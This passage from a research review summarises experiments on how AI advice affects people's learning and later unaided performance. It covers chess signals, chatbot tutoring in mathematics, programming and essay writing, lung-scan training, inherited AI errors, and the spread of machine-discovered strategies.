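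An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a revealed move adds 12 percentage points to a player's chance of winning, but the player then plays the next three moves worse than usual and loses one point on each, for a net gain of nine points. An alert adds only five points at first, but the player then plays the next three moves slightly better than usual and gains half a point on each, for a total of 6.5. The gain from the alert is 42% of the gain from the revealed move when only the advised move is counted, and 72% when all four moves are.

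Attention signals gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but less experienced players gained less from them. This makes sense because knowing that a position is critical is of little use to someone who can't find the right move. Replacing answers with alerts would therefore help some people learn to think for themselves but leave others making more errors.

One plausible reason players did worse after a revealed move is that they had not done the thinking that normally comes with choosing a move. A player who finds a strong attack has usually worked out how the opponent might reply, but a player who is given the first move has not. Players made the revealed moves quickly and then slowed down, which supports this explanation. One participant told the researchers, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating", according to INSEAD Knowledge's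 *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*.

The second reason is that the best move may have led to a harder position, so a player who receives an engine's move could make more mistakes even after thinking as hard as usual. Narayanan and colleagues addressed this problem by choosing moves to suit a player's level.

A better position can also make later errors more visible. A player who is given a winning move can lose that advantage on the next turn, which a player who missed the move no longer has to lose. If researchers measure mistakes by how much a move worsens a player's prospects, some of the increase could come from players having more to lose.

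Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing players who reached the same position, some by finding the move after an alert and others by being told it. If those who were told still did worse, the difficulty of the position could not be the reason. The comparison would still favour the alerts somewhat, because players who find a move themselves tend to be stronger. A better version would also match players by rating, or show some of them the best move only after they had spent a minute looking for it.

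However, chess players don't always accept good advice. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked tournament players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their evaluations after advice from a stronger or weaker player. The players ignored too much of the advice. Weaker players lost more than stronger players by sticking to their first evaluation, so the advice didn't narrow the gap between them as it could have.

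The advice in that experiment came from people, and players had already committed to an evaluation before they saw it. Both facts could explain why these players were less willing to follow advice than the players who received action signals. Modern chess players know that an engine is far better than any human, so they have good reason to accept its move without question. For a single move, this reliance is appropriate, and players would lose more games if they relied on the engine too little.

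### Whether a reason helps people manage alone

If players struggle after a revealed move because they don't understand it, an explanation might help. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) with online workers who said they knew the basic rules of chess. The workers solved up to ten practice puzzles and then up to five test puzzles. The puzzles used forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one.

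During practice, participants tried to find the best move themselves, and the system recommended one only after they had made a mistake. One group received the recommendation alone. A second also received an uninformative explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". The third received an informative one, such as that the pawn attacked both the king and the rook. Participants had no such guidance on the test puzzles.

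The researchers gave each attempt a score that combined the number of moves with the time taken:

- score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Every puzzle needed two correct moves from the participant, so solving one in 32 seconds without a mistake scored 1 ÷ √64, or 0.125. The average scores were as follows:

| Help after a mistake in practice | Practice score | Test score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
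| Recommended move only | 0.119 | 0.110 | −7% |
| Move and empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 | −21% |
| Move and real explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 | +2% |

The group with empty explanations had the highest average score in practice and the lowest in the test. In the test, the group with real explanations scored significantly higher than the group with empty ones. Their scores of 0.129 and 0.102 correspond to solving a puzzle without mistakes in about 30 and 48 seconds, respectively.

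The experiment did not show that real explanations were better than none, because the difference between those groups was not statistically significant. It is also unclear why people given empty explanations did worse than people given none. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that empty explanations gave people confidence in the AI and in themselves without teaching them anything. But these two groups' test scores were close, so the difference may be due to chance.

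The results are more uncertain because the researchers removed attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or had more than ten mistakes. This left 97% of the practice attempts but only 56% of the test attempts. The proportion removed from the test was almost the same in all three groups, so the selection probably didn't create the ranking. However, the remaining scores describe people who could solve the puzzles reasonably well, and leave out many of the failures that would be most informative about over-reliance. The score also combines speed with accuracy, so it doesn't show how many wrong moves each group made.

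Participants could not tell which explanations were useful. In a questionnaire afterwards, the three groups were about equally satisfied, and the group given real explanations rated them no more explanatory than the group given empty ones rated theirs. People's opinion of an adviser is therefore a poor guide to whether it is teaching them anything.

The power-plant agent also gave real reasons, but its users did not learn more than the self-taught, possibly because its reasons were harder to reuse. "The water level is low" explains what to do now, whereas "this is a fork" names a pattern that came up again in the test puzzles. The timing of the help could matter as much as the content of the explanations. The chess participants always tried a move before they saw the answer, while the power-plant participants could ask for the agent's choice at any step.

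### When the result comes long after the advice

The advisers in the power plant and chess experiments were nearly perfect. When advisers are less reliable, people need to work out which advice to stop following, and this is much harder if they see the result only after a long series of decisions. Researchers who train AI systems face the same difficulty, which they call the credit assignment problem.

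*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) reports an experiment that used a naval war game. It analysed the play of 26 people, who each commanded five aircraft in six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, players decided how many aircraft to send to attack the enemy's carrier and how many to defend their own. One AI recommended a number for attack and another recommended a number for defence. Players could therefore receive up to 14 recommendations in a game but only one final score.

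Both advisers had weaknesses, but the defence adviser's mattered more. It tended to send several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Each aircraft stayed active for only two minutes, so this could leave too few for later. Players scored higher when they defended late and gradually. The other adviser recommended attacking early, but the timing of attacks had a smaller effect on the score.

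After a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they kept the same defence. After a good game, they were much more likely to keep attacking early. Players sometimes changed their defence after a loss, but they tended to change it only slightly instead of moving to the late, gradual approach that worked best. After especially heavy losses, they became more cautious overall, which took them further from that approach. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions and the wrong adviser for their failures.

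Their evidence for blame is indirect because they inferred it from changes in play. They also gave players questionnaires about each adviser's mistakes but did not analyse the answers. Delaying an attack can be a sensible reaction to poor defence, because it keeps aircraft in reserve. A player who did this may have correctly seen that the defence was failing and tried an ineffective fix. Players could also see a running score during the game, so they had some feedback before the end.

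The right correction is also hard to determine exactly. Parakh and Feigh identified the best approach from players' scores but did not prove it was optimal. They compared players' decisions with the advice the AIs gave when playing without a human, but once a player departed from that advice, the game changed and so did the advice. Two players who followed their advisers equally often could therefore have received quite different recommendations.

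The result still suggests a limit on learning from experience. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, immediate feedback was easy to interpret because each puzzle had one piece of advice and one result. In a long task, someone can notice that they are doing badly, decide to rely less on AI, and then reject the advice that was helping them.

### What a sequence adds to the measurement of reliance

In the power plant and chess experiments, people who followed the agent were almost always following good advice. By the measures used for single decisions, their reliance was appropriate, and following the agent more often would have looked like an improvement. Any harm appeared only later, in the moves they made without the agent or in what they failed to understand.

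The harm also depends on when the help stops. A chess player who receives the best move five times in a game has to take over five times and may find the position unfamiliar, a problem that a player helped on every turn never faces. Occasional help can therefore lead to more errors on unaided moves than constant help or none, even though it may still improve the overall result. Experiments on independent decisions can't detect this effect.

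Small deviations also matter more in a sequence. If a novice copies an expert on 95% of moves and makes their own choice on the rest, the chance that they copy all of the first 30 moves is only 21% (0.95^30). In the other 79% of cases, they leave the expert's path at least once and may face a situation that the expert would have avoided. The expert can advise them on how to recover if it is still available, but without it, someone who has only ever followed its path has had little practice at recovering. The self-taught power-plant operators had plenty of such practice, which fits their better answers about unfamiliar states of the plant.

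Letting people fail in a simulator may therefore be worthwhile if they learn enough from it to make fewer errors later. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they do. The power-plant test came straight after practice, the chess-puzzle test was part of the same session, and the effect of revealed moves was measured only over the rest of the same game. A player who loses track of the game after a revealed move may be just as strong the next day. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes a 12-week experiment on lasting skill, in which more than 200 chess-club students trained with alerts and some also had a button that revealed the best move.

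## Experiments that train people with AI and then take it away

The power-plant study was too small to show whether help in training changed how well people ran the plant later. Larger randomised experiments have covered fractions, programming, essays and lung scans. People who trained with a chatbot usually did worse on the later test, but students writing essays and novices reading lung scans did better.

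### Fractions, reading and puzzles

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three online experiments with 1,222 US adults. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems that got gradually harder. Some had a chatbot built on GPT-5 beside the problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the right answer. The chatbot then disappeared, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

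People who had trained with the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the gap is probably inflated, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 training problems. This removed people who were bad at fractions from the group working alone, whereas people with the chatbot could stay in by copying its answers.

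The rule and an attention check together excluded 43 of the 163 people working alone and only six of the 191 with the chatbot. If none of the excluded people could have solved any of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how little the first experiment can establish by itself.

The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this problem. Everyone first did three easy problems alone, and Liu and colleagues dropped people who got all three wrong. This rule and the attention check together excluded about 12% of the chatbot group and 13% of the group working alone. People working alone also had a panel of worked examples that disappeared before the final problems, so both groups lost a source of help at that point. The gap in final scores shrank, with the chatbot group scoring 71% and the other group 77%. The chatbot group still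 skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Skipped problems counted as unsolved, so these scores combine mistakes with giving up. Excluding skipped problems, people who had trained with the chatbot got about 19% of the final problems wrong, compared with about 16% for people who had worked alone, so mistakes increased by only about three percentage points.

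Liu and colleagues also asked the chatbot group in the second experiment how they had used it:

| Use of the chatbot in training | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't establish that asking for answers does the damage and asking for hints is harmless. People who ignored the chatbot scored 89%, 12 points higher than people who never had one, even though both groups trained without AI. The most likely reason is that people who turn down help tend to be better at fractions or more determined. People who asked for hints could differ from people who asked for answers in the same way.

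The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems beforehand, but such a short test can't distinguish people who are good from people who are very good. People who asked for answers fell 11 points below their own earlier score, while the other groups held steady or improved. This makes initial skill a less convincing explanation for their low scores, though it doesn't rule out lower motivation.

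The third experiment tested reading comprehension. Participants read two short texts that disagreed, for example about whether esports are sports, and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. They answered five questions with or without the chatbot and then three alone. Among the 168 people analysed, those who had trained with the chatbot got 76% of the final questions right, compared with 89% for the others. The chatbot group also skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

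The people who worked alone probably gained little reading skill from answering five questions. It is more plausible that the chatbot group put in less effort once the chatbot was gone. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who rarely work alone don't find out what they can do, but they tested neither idea. Practice may have mattered more with fractions, because one of the three final problems had already appeared in training, and people who had worked it out themselves had a better chance of remembering how to solve it.

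Participants answered the final questions right after the chatbot was removed, following a session of about 15 minutes. The result could therefore reflect a drop in effort that wears off within the hour, or the start of an effect that builds up with daily use.

Deducting points for help gives people a reason to try alone first. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 adults solving logic puzzles, each of which required putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants solved puzzles alone for about eight minutes, trained for 20 minutes and then solved more alone. One group trained without AI. Participants in the other two earned one point per solved puzzle and could give up either 0.1 or 0.18 points to see the correct position of a randomly chosen object. This simulated adviser was always right, but the researchers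 did not tell participants so.

People asked for help an average of 6.7 times at the lower price and 3.3 times at the higher one, and 33 of the 82 people with access never asked. Wu and colleagues measured skill as objects placed correctly per minute. From the first phase to the last, it rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI was significant only in a one-sided test that accepted a 10% risk of a false positive.

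Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups. People who had trained with cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had trained without AI and 87 for those who had paid more for help. Cheap help may therefore have slowed people down, but there is no sign that it led them to make more errors.

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of training time each person spent working alone before asking for help. People with a larger share improved more, even after the researchers adjusted for initial ability, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. In their model, one extra minute of independent work out of the 20 went with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end. When people ask for help may therefore matter more than how often they ask. But the link between independent work and improvement was only just distinguishable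 from zero, and people who enjoyed the puzzles might have both tried longer and improved more.

### Answers or hints

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, directly tested the effects of different types of help on nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took a closed-book exam. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

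Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook, others with a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, and a third set with a version of that chatbot that gave hints. Teachers had supplied the hint version with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to guide students without giving away the answer.

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
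| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Hint-giving chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Compared with students who used a textbook, those with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice and 17% lower on the exam. These are relative changes, so the exam loss was about five marks out of 100. Students with the hint version scored 127% higher in practice, but there was no detectable difference in their exam scores. The exam results are compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain, so the hint version prevented most or all of the harm.

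The two scores for the plain chatbot also allow a rough break-even calculation, based on the one from the theory of copying. Students gained about 14 marks per 100 in practice and lost about five per 100 afterwards. If the loss lasted long enough, it would cancel the gain once students had done about two and a half unaided problems for every practice problem. This probably overstates the chatbot's benefit in a school, where practice marks have little value except as a sign of learning.

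The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. Its errors could have taught students the wrong methods, so *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working-paper version of the study, compared exam problems by how often the chatbot had erred on the matching practice problem. The errors sharply reduced practice scores but made little difference to exam scores.

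The researchers conclude that students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". They estimate that about two thirds of the exam loss would have remained even if the chatbot had never made a mistake, though this estimate is imprecise and the remaining loss could be zero. But the fraction experiments also suggest that a chatbot can cause a loss without making mistakes, because Liu and colleagues gave theirs the correct solutions and people still did worse afterwards.

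The hint version of the chatbot withheld answers and also had the correct solutions, so comparing it with the plain version can't show how much each feature helped. Testing a plain chatbot that had the solutions would have separated the two effects. Students misjudged how the chatbots affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the hint version thought it had improved their exam performance.

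Adults learning something new for work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution to either task. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

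Programmers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 15 percentage points (50% compared with 65%). However, Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, and a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the averages as 50% and 67%.

The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. People without the assistant had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them this skill. People need the same skill to catch mistakes in AI-written code. Someone who learns with an assistant could therefore be more likely to over-rely on it later, although Shen and Tamkin did not test that.

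The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time either. People averaged about 23 minutes with it and 25 without, and some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. But four of the 26 people without the assistant ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. Because the time limit cut those four short, the averages understate the assistant's advantage.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of people using the assistant and grouped them by how they used it. Twelve people relied on it to write or fix their code, and their subgroups' average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. Twelve others asked for explanations or used it only for conceptual questions, and their subgroups averaged from 65% to 86%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. The 86% average came from only two people, who had the assistant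 write the code and then questioned it until they understood. As with the fraction problems, people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

Online studies can't easily stop participants from using AI. In one early trial of the programming study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in another about 25% did so despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Liu and colleagues mostly relied on asking participants not to use AI. The true loss was smaller than six points if people in the group working alone secretly used AI on the final problems, and larger if people who had just lost the chatbot opened another one.

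### Experiments in which AI improved later performance

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) supervised 211 undergraduates at a US college in person, which makes cheating harder, and found that AI improved learning. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. Students in some rooms could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool, while those in other rooms could use only ordinary sources such as Wikipedia. They all then answered five questions without help.

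Students without AI got 56% of these questions right, and access to AI raised scores by seven percentage points. This is a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, which would move an average student ahead of about 61% of the students without AI. About 70% of the students with access used AI, so the gain among those who used it was probably larger.

A week later, students returned for ten more questions, which they had not expected. Those who had had access to AI scored about four percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 50%. Roughly half of the original gain remained when measured in percentage points, and three quarters when measured in standard deviations (0.21). The two measures differ because scores varied less on the longer test. This is suggestive but not conclusive evidence of a lasting gain, since a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if AI had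 no effect. Students who had used AI also wrote somewhat better essays in the second session, though this result is similarly uncertain.

Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, even with supervisors in the room. Students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test, for example by looking things up. Excluding students the supervisors caught reduces the gain to 0.24 standard deviations, and excluding those who admitted breaking the rules reduces it to 0.15. Nobody appears to have broken the rules in the second session.

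Both groups spent about 33 minutes learning, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching for information. Over half of them asked the AI to explain concepts, while 29% asked it to draft text. In the second fraction experiment, by contrast, most people with a chatbot used it mainly to get answers.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students by how they had used ChatGPT. Students who had it do the work produced far better first essays, by 1.5 standard deviations, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had AI. Those who used it only to help them understand kept most of their gain on the test. But only 9% of users, probably six or seven people, had the AI do the work throughout, and again they chose to use it that way.

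Other studies also found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports learning gains of 17% among people given mathematics help written by ChatGPT, compared with 1.85% among those given no help. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Losses are therefore not the usual result in this research, although many of the studies used tools designed for teaching, which are harder to use for ready answers.

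AI can also help people learn when it gives them something close to an answer. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity*, studied medical novices who were learning to diagnose lung cancer from scans. The AI estimated how likely each scan was to show cancer and listed six features to explain its estimate. In their first experiment, the researchers varied whether novices had the AI while they trained, while they diagnosed a later set of real cases, both or neither. The novices' accuracy on the later cases was as follows:

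| | No AI on the later cases | AI on the later cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained without AI** | 68% | 75% |
| **Trained with AI** | 71% | 81% |

Training with AI raised unassisted performance by three points, as the column without AI shows. The 81% is close to the level of experienced radiologists, which He and colleagues put at 78% to 93%, but the novices had AI help.

Novices who had trained with AI improved slightly when working without it and raised fewer false alarms, but the share of cancers they caught fell by about five percentage points. The evidence for this fall is weak, but if it is real, the training may have done more harm than good, because missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

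Novices who had trained with AI also rejected less of its correct advice on the later cases (16%) than novices who had trained without it (23%). Both groups rejected about two thirds of the AI's wrong advice. Training with the AI reduced under-reliance without a significant increase in over-reliance.

In He and colleagues' second experiment, one group had the AI for the first 15 of 30 cases but not for the last 15. On the last 15, they were ten percentage points more accurate than people who had never had AI, and the share of cancers they caught was also ten points higher. Another group trained with the AI's probability estimates but not the features that explained them, and was later about five points more accurate than the group without AI. Novices can therefore learn from an AI's estimates even without explanations, presumably by noticing what the scans it rated as likely cancers had in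 common.

He and colleagues also simulated panels in which a third novice settled any disagreement between two others. Having the AI on the first 15 cases made novices less likely to share errors on the last 15, so second opinions became more useful. Having it only in training did not produce this benefit.

### Why the results disagree

The table compares unassisted performance after training with and without AI.

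| Study and task | People | Help in training | Delay before the test | Result, with AI against without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first experiment | 305 adults | Chatbot that gave answers | None | 57% against 74%, probably inflated |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second experiment | 585 adults | Chatbot that gave answers | None | 71% against 77% |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | 168 adults | Chatbot that gave answers | None | 76% against 89% |
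| Wu and colleagues, logic puzzles | 124 adults | Correct positions, for a price | Short break | Similar accuracy, slower after cheap help |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Nearly 1,000 students in three groups | Plain chatbot | Same session | 27% against 32% |
| Bastani and colleagues, mathematics | Same study | Hint-giving chatbot | Same session | 32% against 32% |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming | 52 programmers | Chatbot that could write the code | Same session | 50% against 65% |
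| Contractor and Reyes, learning a topic | 211 students | Any AI tool | None, then one week | 7 points higher, then 4 points higher |
| He and colleagues, lung scans, first experiment | Medical novices | AI predictions with features | Next phase | 71% against 68% |
| He and colleagues, lung scans, second experiment | Medical novices | AI on the first 15 cases | None | 10 points higher |

The programmers had the largest loss among the chatbot experiments, at 0.74 standard deviations, but they were also the smallest sample, where chance can exaggerate a difference most. The losses were about 0.2 standard deviations in the second fraction experiment and in the Turkish school with the plain chatbot, both of which had far more participants. This is slightly smaller than the immediate gain that Contractor and Reyes found.

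The type of help often matters. Besides the comparison of chatbots in Turkey, Contractor and Reyes describe five experiments that randomly steered people towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four of these six experiments, steering people towards understanding raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam scores. Fan also describes a trial with 968 people who practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. But the type of help can't fully explain why the studies disagree, because Contractor and Reyes's students had an ordinary chatbot and still learned more.

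The most popular explanation is that AI reduces learning when it does people's thinking for them. This fits how people used AI in the fraction, puzzle, programming and essay experiments. It is probably at least partly right, given how consistently the pattern appears, but no experiment in Fan's review tested it by randomly assigning how much of the thinking people did themselves.

People's aims may matter too. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded correct test answers with lottery tickets. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Liu and colleagues also paid people regardless of their answers, and told those in the second experiment that they could ask the chatbot for solutions. Copying makes sense for someone who only wants to finish. No study in the table varied the goal while keeping the task and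 the AI the same, so this explanation is a guess.

The value of the AI may also depend on what people would have had without it. Participants in the fraction and puzzle experiments saw the correct solution after a mistake whether or not they had AI, so its answers added little information. Students learning about gene editing could get explanations from a chatbot that their other sources might not have offered, and the AI's estimates gave novice radiologists extra examples to learn from. The type of task may matter too, since a clear explanation may be enough to answer questions about carbon capture, while dividing fractions or fixing code takes practice. Researchers could test both ideas by giving people the same chatbot for facts and for procedures, with and without an answer key for the comparison group.

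Time is another possible explanation. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same 35 minutes, and students with AI used almost all of it. At home, students might finish early and stop. In a study of Chinese secondary students that Contractor and Reyes cite, the exam losses from using AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as their classmates without AI scored the same as those classmates. This comparison is also observational, since students chose how quickly to work.

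The delay before the test doesn't seem to explain why some results are positive and others negative. Contractor and Reyes found a gain after a week, but Fan describes a 120-person trial in which those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others on a surprise test 45 days later. That loss is hard to attribute to a brief drop in effort after the chatbot was taken away. It suggests that at least some of the harm from training with AI lasts for weeks.

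## Experiments on whether people keep the AI's mistakes and discoveries

Someone who gets help from an AI may remember only its answer to one case, or may learn a rule and apply it to others. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives the example of a sports drink that improved the performance of trained athletes. A person might remember only that the drink works, or might learn to ask whether a study tested the people a claim is about, a rule that applies to any topic. A copied answer affects one decision, but a copied rule can affect every later decision of the same kind, even when the AI is no longer available.

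### An adviser that is wrong about one type of case

In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) tested whether medical students would pick up a rule from a faulty adviser. The 86 students, whose average age was about 20, classified simulated tissue samples as positive or negative for an invented disease. Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, and the more common colour determined the right answer. Some students learned that mostly dark samples were positive, and others learned the reverse. All first had to pass a short practice round.

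Half of the students then classified 60 samples with advice from a simulated AI, while the other half worked alone. The AI mislabelled all ten samples that had 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and labelled the other 50 correctly. The researchers kept this type out of the first ten samples so that early errors would not put students off the AI's advice. They did not tell students how accurate the AI was or whether their own answers were right.

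In the assessment phase, everyone classified 25 new samples alone. The students made errors at the following rates:

| Samples | Trained with AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% dark, training phase | 35% | 1% |
| 40% dark, assessment phase | 26% | 1% |
| All other types, training phase | 0% | 1% |
| All other types, assessment phase | 0% | 2% |

About three quarters of the extra errors on the 40% dark samples therefore remained after the AI was gone. The assessment also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In 76% of cases, students who had trained with the AI gave these samples the label it had wrongly given to the 40% dark samples, compared with 39% for the other students. The AI had never labelled an evenly split sample, so students could not have been repeating a remembered answer.

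The AI in this experiment was wrong about 17% of the samples, while students working alone were wrong about 1%, so it was not an expert agent. On the 20 assessment samples that had a right answer, students who had trained with the AI made an average of about 1.3 errors, compared with about 0.35 for students who had trained without it. At these error rates, training with the AI would have reduced total errors only if the problem type made up less than about 7% of the samples.

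### How much of the mistake remains

Vicente and Matute introduced this design in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), where they tested psychology students and people recruited online. They used it again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) to test whether warnings reduce inherited errors. The table shows error rates on the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. For the 2026 experiment, it includes only people who had AI help without a warning and people who never had AI help.

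| Experiment | People | With the AI | Alone afterwards | Alone, with no earlier AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, second experiment | 199 adults | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2023, third experiment | 197 adults | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| Vicente and colleagues, 2025 | 86 medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% |
| Vicente and Matute, 2026, third experiment | 162 adults | 35% | 24% | 6% |

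People followed the wrong advice at almost the same rate in every experiment, but the share of the extra errors that remained afterwards ranged from just under half to almost nine tenths. The mistake persisted most in the third 2023 experiment, where the AI was wrong about a quarter of the samples instead of a sixth. More frequent errors may have made the false pattern easier to learn, though the experiments also differed in other ways.

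The third 2023 experiment also tested whether practising alone first would protect people from the AI's errors. Half of the participants first classified 40 samples without the AI and got only 7% of the problem type wrong. When the AI then began giving advice, their error rate on that type rose to 37%. Across both halves, 81% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's advice.

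People varied widely around these averages. Among those who had the AI first in that experiment, individual error rates when working alone had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points. It would have been about 15 if everyone had been equally likely to repeat the mistake. So some people probably adopted the AI's rule almost completely, while many others ignored it.

### A new rule or a slow return to the old one

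Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have kept making errors without the AI either because they had stopped looking closely at the samples and needed time to start again, or because they had learned a new rule from the AI. If they only needed time, their errors should have declined as they worked alone, but errors did not fall significantly in the third 2023 experiment. The answers on evenly split samples also suggest that people had learned something they could apply to new cases.

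The new rule could be a shifted threshold. Suppose a student at first calls a sample positive if more than 50% of its cells are dark, but lowers this threshold to about 35% after seeing the AI call 40% dark samples positive. The student will now misclassify the 40% dark samples and call the evenly split ones positive. Samples with 60% dark cells become easier because they are further from the threshold, and samples with 30% dark cells become harder because they are closer.

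The detailed results fit this explanation. In the third 2023 experiment, people working alone after using the AI misclassified 5% of the 30% dark samples, although the AI had always been right about these. People who had not yet used the AI misclassified almost none. On the 60% dark samples, people who had used the AI made fewer errors than those who had not (1% against 4%). In the 2026 experiment, the AI's mistake was on the 60% dark samples instead, and the pattern reversed. People who had used the AI without a warning made more errors than the control group on 70% dark samples (4% against 0%) and fewer on 40% dark samples (6% against 13%). These differences are small and some could be due to chance, but they are consistent across the two experiments.

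If the threshold did shift, the AI may not have taught the medical students anything useful. Vicente and colleagues interpret the slightly lower error rate on other samples as a modest improvement in skill, but a shifted threshold would also produce it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about a later experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, in which people appeared to learn a hidden diagnostic criterion from an AI. Higher accuracy on selected cases can mean that people distinguish the cases better, or only that they have become more inclined to give one of the answers. Researchers need to test cases on both sides of the threshold to find out which.

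### Passing on a machine's discovery

People can also keep a useful rule. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, studied a strategy that people rarely find by themselves. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points with each move, and could see only the next possible moves. Avoiding losses and repeatedly taking the 200-point moves earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points each to reach a part of the network where moves earned 400, for a maximum of 2,650.

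The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three players in the first generation were machines that had discovered the strategy after about five minutes of training. The other 15 populations were entirely human. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They watched that player solve four networks, repeated the moves and tried each network themselves. They then solved four new networks alone, which the next generation could watch. No participant saw the same network twice, so memorising the moves did not help.

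In the human populations, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the populations that started with machines, 90% of second-generation players chose to learn from a machine. The strategy lasted to the final generation in nine of these 15 populations. By then, every player in the 15 populations had a chain of teachers that led back to a machine.

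Average scores per network were higher in the populations that had started with machines:

| Generation | Started with machines | Humans only | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1,887 | 1,482 | 405 |
| Fifth | 1,815 | 1,586 | 229 |

More than half of the advantage therefore remained after three further rounds of learning from other people. The gap narrowed mostly because the human populations improved. Many people who learned from the machines could also explain the strategy. In the later generations, 2.7% of players described it in writing before they watched a demonstration, and 39.8% did afterwards.

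The figure of nine in 15 is a generous measure of survival, because Brinkmann and colleagues counted the strategy as present in a generation if at least one of its eight players averaged more than 2,000 points. The last generation's average score of 1,815 also suggests that many players had not mastered the strategy.

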